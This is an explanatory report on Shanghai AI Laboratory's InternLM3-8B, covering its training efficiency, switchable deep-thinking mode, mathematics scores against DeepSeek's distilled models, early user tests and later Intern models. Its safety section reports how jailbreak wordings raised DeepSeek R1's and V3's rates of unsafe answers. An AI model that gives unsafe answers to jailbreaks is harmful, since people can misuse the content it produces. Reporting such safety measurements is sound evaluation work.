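| YuLan-Mini | 2.4 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1.6 × 10²² |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.3 billion | 4 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ |
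| InternLM3-8B | 8.8 billion | 4 trillion | 2.1 × 10²³ |
| MiniCPM4-8B | 8 billion | 8 trillion | 3.8 × 10²³ |

OLMo 2 7B is the closest match to InternLM3. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released it in November 2024 with its training data and code, so anyone can inspect how it was made. It was trained on about as many tokens as InternLM3, using a quarter of the computation used for Llama 3.1 8B. In the institute's own comparison of models before post-training, OLMo 2 averaged 62.9 over ten tests, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 61.8 and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 67.4. Careful training on 4 trillion tokens could therefore match a model trained on 15 trillion.

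Matching Qwen2.5 is harder. OLMo 2 scored 63.7 on MMLU, more than ten points below Qwen2.5's 74.4, whereas the laboratory's table has InternLM3 and Qwen2.5 practically tied. The laboratory's training data may have been better. But InternLM3 is also a fifth larger than OLMo 2, and training text written by stronger models or resembling exam questions would also raise its MMLU score. Without the data, there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

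YuLan-Mini, from Renmin University of China, is much smaller, with 2.4 billion parameters. In *YuLan-Mini*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) report results comparable to leading models of similar size trained on far more data, with particular strength in mathematics and code. Developers can generate useful exercises in those subjects and check many of the answers automatically. The results support the idea behind the laboratory's synthetic data, although success at this size doesn't guarantee the same at 8 billion parameters. YuLan-Mini is also another example of the problem with thinking density, because it used so few tokens that an average score of just 18.5 would equal InternLM3's value.

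MiniCPM4's developers later made almost the same claim as the laboratory. They trained their 8-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens and compared it with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which was trained on 36 trillion, again a ratio of 4.5. *Ultra-Efficient LLMs on End Devices* (2025), their technical report, puts the model ahead of open models of similar size. As part of choosing their data, they added candidate text to the last stage of training of a nearly finished model and measured whether it helped, a test that took little compute. The laboratory has not offered this kind of direct evidence about InternLM3's data.

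Together, these models make it believable that InternLM3 reached the level of Llama 3.1 with about a quarter of the data. It may also have matched Qwen2.5, but that claim depends more on the laboratory's word.

The laboratory has since become more open about pre-training. In July 2026 it launched ArchSpace, a public platform for testing new model designs, and promised to release every saved version of the models, the training logs and the failed experiments. The announcement, 机器之心's *告别「小道消息」与研发黑盒！上海AI实验室探索「全开放预训练」开源模式* (2026), criticizes most "open" releases for providing only final weights or a technical report and leaving out how the developers got there. InternLM3 came with only the weights. For its largest tests, ArchSpace follows the training process of Olmo 3, a successor to OLMo 2, with about 6.2 trillion tokens and models of up to 8 billion parameters. It keeps that process fixed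 and varies the model design. Keeping the design fixed and replacing Olmo 3's data with InternLM3's would test the 4-trillion-token claim directly, but the announcement does not mention InternLM3's data.

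## Two response modes in one model, and how InternLM3 was received

Shanghai AI Laboratory's main claim for InternLM3, apart from its low training cost, was that one model could both chat normally and think at length. The user switches between these modes by changing the system prompt and keeps the same weights, whereas using two models means storing both and deciding which one gets each question.

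### How the switch works

Normal mode uses the short system prompt that gives the model's name and maker. The deep thinking prompt, about a page long, tells the model it is an expert mathematician with competition experience and lists five stages: understanding the problem, analysing it from several angles, planning a solution, proving each step and checking the result repeatedly. The stages resemble InternThinker's meta-actions, but the model does not have to name one before starting it. The prompt also asks for the final answer in a box, which makes it easy for grading software to find, and allows 8,192 tokens.

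That limit is only a sentence in the prompt. The software that runs the model applies its own cap, which may differ. One of the InternLM team's three code examples for deep thinking sets the cap at 2,048 tokens, so a longer solution would stop partway through.

All three examples use the same problem, about the function f(x) = eˣ − ax − a³. It asks for the tangent at x = 1 when a = 1, and then for the values of a that give the function a local minimum below zero. The solution is short:

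- When a = 1, f(1) = e − 2 and the slope f′(1) is e − 1, so the tangent is y = (e − 1)x − 1.
- In general the slope is eˣ − a. It is never zero if a is zero or negative, so there is a minimum only when a is positive, at x = ln a.
- The minimum is a − a ln a − a³. Dividing by a shows that this is negative when a² + ln a > 1. The left side rises with a and equals 1 at a = 1, so the answer is a > 1.

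A hasty solver might forget to rule out negative values of a. The prompt includes an instruction to look for such special cases. But this problem can be solved in a few lines, and long thinking should help more on problems where the first approach fails.

The prompt suits mathematics and little else. Someone who wanted a long analysis of a contract would have to rewrite the prompt. The laboratory published no deep thinking scores for subjects outside mathematics, such as science or code.

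### Training for both modes

Prompting alone can't produce this behavior. Researchers had been asking models to "think step by step" since 2022 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*), but that did not turn ordinary chat models into reasoning models. According to ModelScope, the laboratory had to build InternThinker separately, but a "merged training" scheme let it combine ordinary chat and reasoning in InternLM3.

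The simplest such scheme would pair long solutions with the deep thinking prompt and ordinary replies with the short one, so that the model learns which style goes with which prompt. The laboratory has not said whether it did this, how much of each kind of data it used, whether it used reinforcement learning, or whether InternThinker wrote the long solutions.

For the chat data, the researchers used a "World Knowledge Tree", presumably a branching catalogue of topics, to label instructions and write new ones, and had several AI agents write the replies. Such a catalogue could reveal gaps, such as thousands of questions about cooking but only a few about customs law. ModelScope does not give the tree's size or explain how the agents divided the work.

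DeepSeek published much more about R1's fine-tuning data. Guo and colleagues count 804,745 examples, including about 395,000 in mathematics, averaging 6,094 tokens, and about 178,000 on general subjects, averaging 1,420. In this data, replies to simple messages such as "hello" have no chain of thought. R1 therefore also learned from both long reasoning and ordinary conversation, but it has no switch between the two modes, and the length of its thinking depends on the question.

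### Mathematics scores and DeepSeek's small models

DeepSeek released R1 along with six smaller models trained on R1's solutions. The table compares scores for three of these smaller models with the InternLM team's scores for its own model and its rivals.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B, deep thinking mode | 20.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.7 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 48.4 |
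| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 |

InternLM3 solved 53 more of the 500 problems in MATH-500 than Qwen2.5 did, too many to be luck. On AIME, it solved one more out of 30. A model that averages six correct out of 30 will typically score about two higher or lower on a given set, so the AIME scores do not show which model is better.

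Neither score shows what deep thinking adds, because the laboratory did not publish InternLM3's scores on the same problems in normal mode. Some of the lead over Qwen2.5 may come from better training data rather than longer thinking. Comparing InternLM3 with InternLM2.5 does not isolate the effect either, because the laboratory also changed the pre-training data. Anyone who downloads InternLM3 could measure the effect by running the 500 problems under both prompts.

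DeepSeek made its small models by training them to imitate a stronger model, a method called distillation. An intermediate version of R1 attempted each problem several times, and DeepSeek kept the correct, readable solutions. It combined about 600,000 reasoning examples with 200,000 others and trained existing open models to reproduce them, going through the set two or three times. The set contains about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of InternLM3's pre-training data. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the small models.

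The 7-billion-parameter version had an advantage because it started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. But the Llama version started from Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B and still scored 50.4 on AIME, two and a half times InternLM3's score. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter version beat InternLM3 on AIME and scored slightly higher on MATH-500.

The comparison is not quite even. Guo and colleagues averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, which makes their scores steadier, and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer, four times the limit in InternLM3's prompt. The higher limit probably matters, because on a collection of 2024 competition problems, the full R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens for thinking, and more than 18,000 on the hardest. If the laboratory tested InternLM3 with a limit of 8,192, many of the harder AIME problems may have needed more tokens than it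 was allowed.

A strong teacher probably mattered even more. In DeepSeek's early attempts to train a 7-billion-parameter model directly by reinforcement learning, the answers got longer and more repetitive without a meaningful gain on AIME. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0 with reinforcement learning alone and 72.6 when trained to imitate R1. R1 came too late to be InternLM3's teacher, but Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview was already available and scored 50.0 in DeepSeek's tests.

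There was little reason, then, to choose InternLM3 for mathematics once DeepSeek's small models were out. It may still have been better at everyday chat, where it had done well against models of its size. Guo and colleagues report only reasoning, science and coding scores for the distilled models, so their results don't show whether it was.

### The claim to be first

ModelScope called InternLM3 the first general model to combine deep thinking with ordinary conversation. This was true among the best-known reasoning models of the time. OpenAI kept o1 separate from GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's preview, InternThinker and QwQ were all separate from their developers' chat models. The broader claim is plausible but unproven, because a lesser-known project could have done it earlier and the laboratory did not say which models it had checked.

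Other developers soon offered the same choice. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a chat model with an optional extended thinking mode, in February 2025. That was less than six weeks after InternLM3, probably too soon for Anthropic to have copied the idea. Alibaba released Qwen3 with both modes in April, but in July the Qwen team went back to separate models to get the best possible quality from each. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, put both modes into GLM-4.5 the same month.

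Qwen's reversal suggests that combining the modes can make each worse. To find out whether this happened to InternLM3, the laboratory would have to train a separate model for each mode on the same data and compare both with the combined one. It has published no such comparison.

The laboratory kept two modes but changed the default. According to InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, the model card for a 35-billion-parameter scientific model, the model thinks at length unless the user turns thinking off. Users now switch modes with a software setting instead of a page of instructions about mathematics. The team advises against turning thinking off when the model works as an agent. It tested the model on text reasoning with a limit of 128,000 tokens, about 16 times the allowance in InternLM3's prompt. InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview-397B* gives a limit of 256,000 for the larger version.

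*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the technical report on the larger model, describes how the researchers first trained separate expert versions for reasoning and for work as an agent, then combined them into one model through distillation. InternLM3 lacked a comparable description of its merged training, which may have worked differently.

On 25 November 2026 the InternLM team released Sage-Interaction, a newer model that holds a spoken conversation in real time and does not make the user choose between a quick reply and a slow one. 杨 (2026) writes in *上海AI Lab开源全双工多模态模型Sage-Interaction* that the model keeps talking while a separate agent works on harder questions in the background, then brings the result into the conversation. This avoids the long silence that deep thinking would otherwise cause, but it needs a second system, which InternLM3 was designed to avoid.

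### Early users and safety

The Chinese blogger Liu Cong, writing as 刘聪NLP (2025), tried InternLM3 on the laboratory's website soon after its release and described the test in *实测书生系列开源的最新模型-InternLM3-8B*. Liu noted that three other Chinese developers had released open models within the same two days, so InternLM3 was competing for attention even before R1.

InternLM3 failed two of Liu's nine everyday questions. It could not reverse the letters of "I love InternLM3", even after Liu reworded the request several times. Liu blamed the way the model divides text into tokens, which is plausible because a model that processes text as whole words or word pieces has no direct access to their letters. InternLM3 correctly identified 9.9 as larger than 9.11, a comparison that bigger models had gotten wrong.

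The other failure was a riddle. A girl changes her exam mark from 38 to 88, and her father hits her because half of the 8 is green and half is red. The solver must explain why he breaks down a little later. The usual answer is that the girl must be red-green colour-blind, since she could not see the difference. A colour-blind girl almost always has a colour-blind father, but this man can see both colours, so he is probably not her biological father. Deep thinking might have helped with these steps of inference, but Liu seems to have used that mode only for the mathematics that followed.

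In deep thinking mode, InternLM3 solved nearly all of Liu's mathematics problems, showing its full reasoning and correcting its own mistakes. Liu was impressed that an 8-billion-parameter model could do this. But the two problems shown came from China's 2024 university entrance exams, and their solutions had been online for about seven months. Liu did not say how many problems the model attempted, so the test supports the claim that the mode works but doesn't establish a success rate.

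At least one other early notice simply repeated the laboratory's claims about data and cost. It is unclear how much attention InternLM3 received compared with R1. Shanghai AI Laboratory still lists a public demo of InternLM3 on its Hugging Face page, but the demo no longer runs.

The InternLM team published a short safety statement with the model. The team says it tried to make the model safe during training, but warns that answers may still contain bias, discrimination or other harmful content. It asks users not to spread such content and disclaims responsibility for the consequences if they do. The statement includes no safety scores or references to outside safety tests.

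InternLM3's two modes need separate safety tests, because a model may be less safe when it reasons at length. In a later version of their paper, Guo and colleagues tested R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model that started from the same pre-trained weights. They asked both models dangerous questions with and without jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. Jailbreaks raised V3's share of unsafe answers from 17.6 to 36.4 per cent, and R1's from 25.2 to 85.9 per cent. DeepSeek's external safety filter cut R1's share with jailbreaks to 4.3 per cent, but people who download the model do not get that filter automatically. R1 and V3 differ in more than the length of their reasoning, so the gap may have other causes.

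### Models built on InternLM3, and what came next

Researchers at the laboratory and several universities built InternVL3, a family of models in seven sizes that handle both images and text (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, *InternVL3*, 2025). The 9-billion-parameter version uses InternLM3 as its language component, and the other six use Qwen2.5.

This gives one of the best tests of the claim that InternLM3's 4 trillion tokens were as effective as 18 trillion. The researchers started from the pre-trained versions of InternLM3 and Qwen2.5-7B, the former unreleased, so differences in chat training can't affect the comparison. The 8- and 9-billion-parameter versions also use the same image component and followed the same training recipe, with about 200 billion further tokens. On a set of image-and-text tests, the version with InternLM3 averaged 72.4 and the one with Qwen2.5-7B 73.3.

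That is close to a tie, as expected if the laboratory's claim is right, although the InternLM3 version was slightly behind despite being larger. The comparison is indirect because it measures skill with images as well as language, and the further training may have narrowed any gap between the two language models.

The laboratory's next large models did not start from InternLM3. Most started from other developers' models:

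| Model | Year | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 | 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B |
| Intern-S1-mini | 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-8B |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 2026 | Intern-S1 |
| Intern-S2-Preview, 35 billion parameters | 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-397B | 2026 | Not named |
| Atria Dawn Preview | 2026 | A 744-billion-parameter model from Z.ai |
| Sage-Interaction | 2026 | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |

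*Atria Dawn* (2026) gives contact addresses at Fudan University. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Hugging Face page hosts the model's weights, but the laboratory's part in the model is unclear.

The laboratory still pre-trained on a large scale after it started building on Qwen. The technical report *Intern-S1* (2025) describes a further 5 trillion tokens of training, more than InternLM3 had in total, with over half from scientific subjects. Intern-S1 uses 28 billion of its 241 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual formula this training took about four times as much computation as pre-training InternLM3. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes enlarging Intern-S1 to a trillion parameters and training it on 6 trillion more tokens. The laboratory therefore had the resources to train another model of InternLM3's size, but chose to add scientific knowledge to a model that already had good general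 abilities.

The laboratory kept part of InternLM3's approach to data for Intern-S1. It again used agents to select text from the web, and this time it published a result. Human checkers found that the share of text on the intended scientific subject rose from about 2 per cent to more than 50 per cent.

InternLM3 may be the last general-purpose language model that the laboratory both trained from scratch and released. The main uncertainty is Intern-S2-Preview-397B, whose technical report describes continued pre-training without naming the starting model. The laboratory still trains smaller models from scratch for research through ArchSpace.
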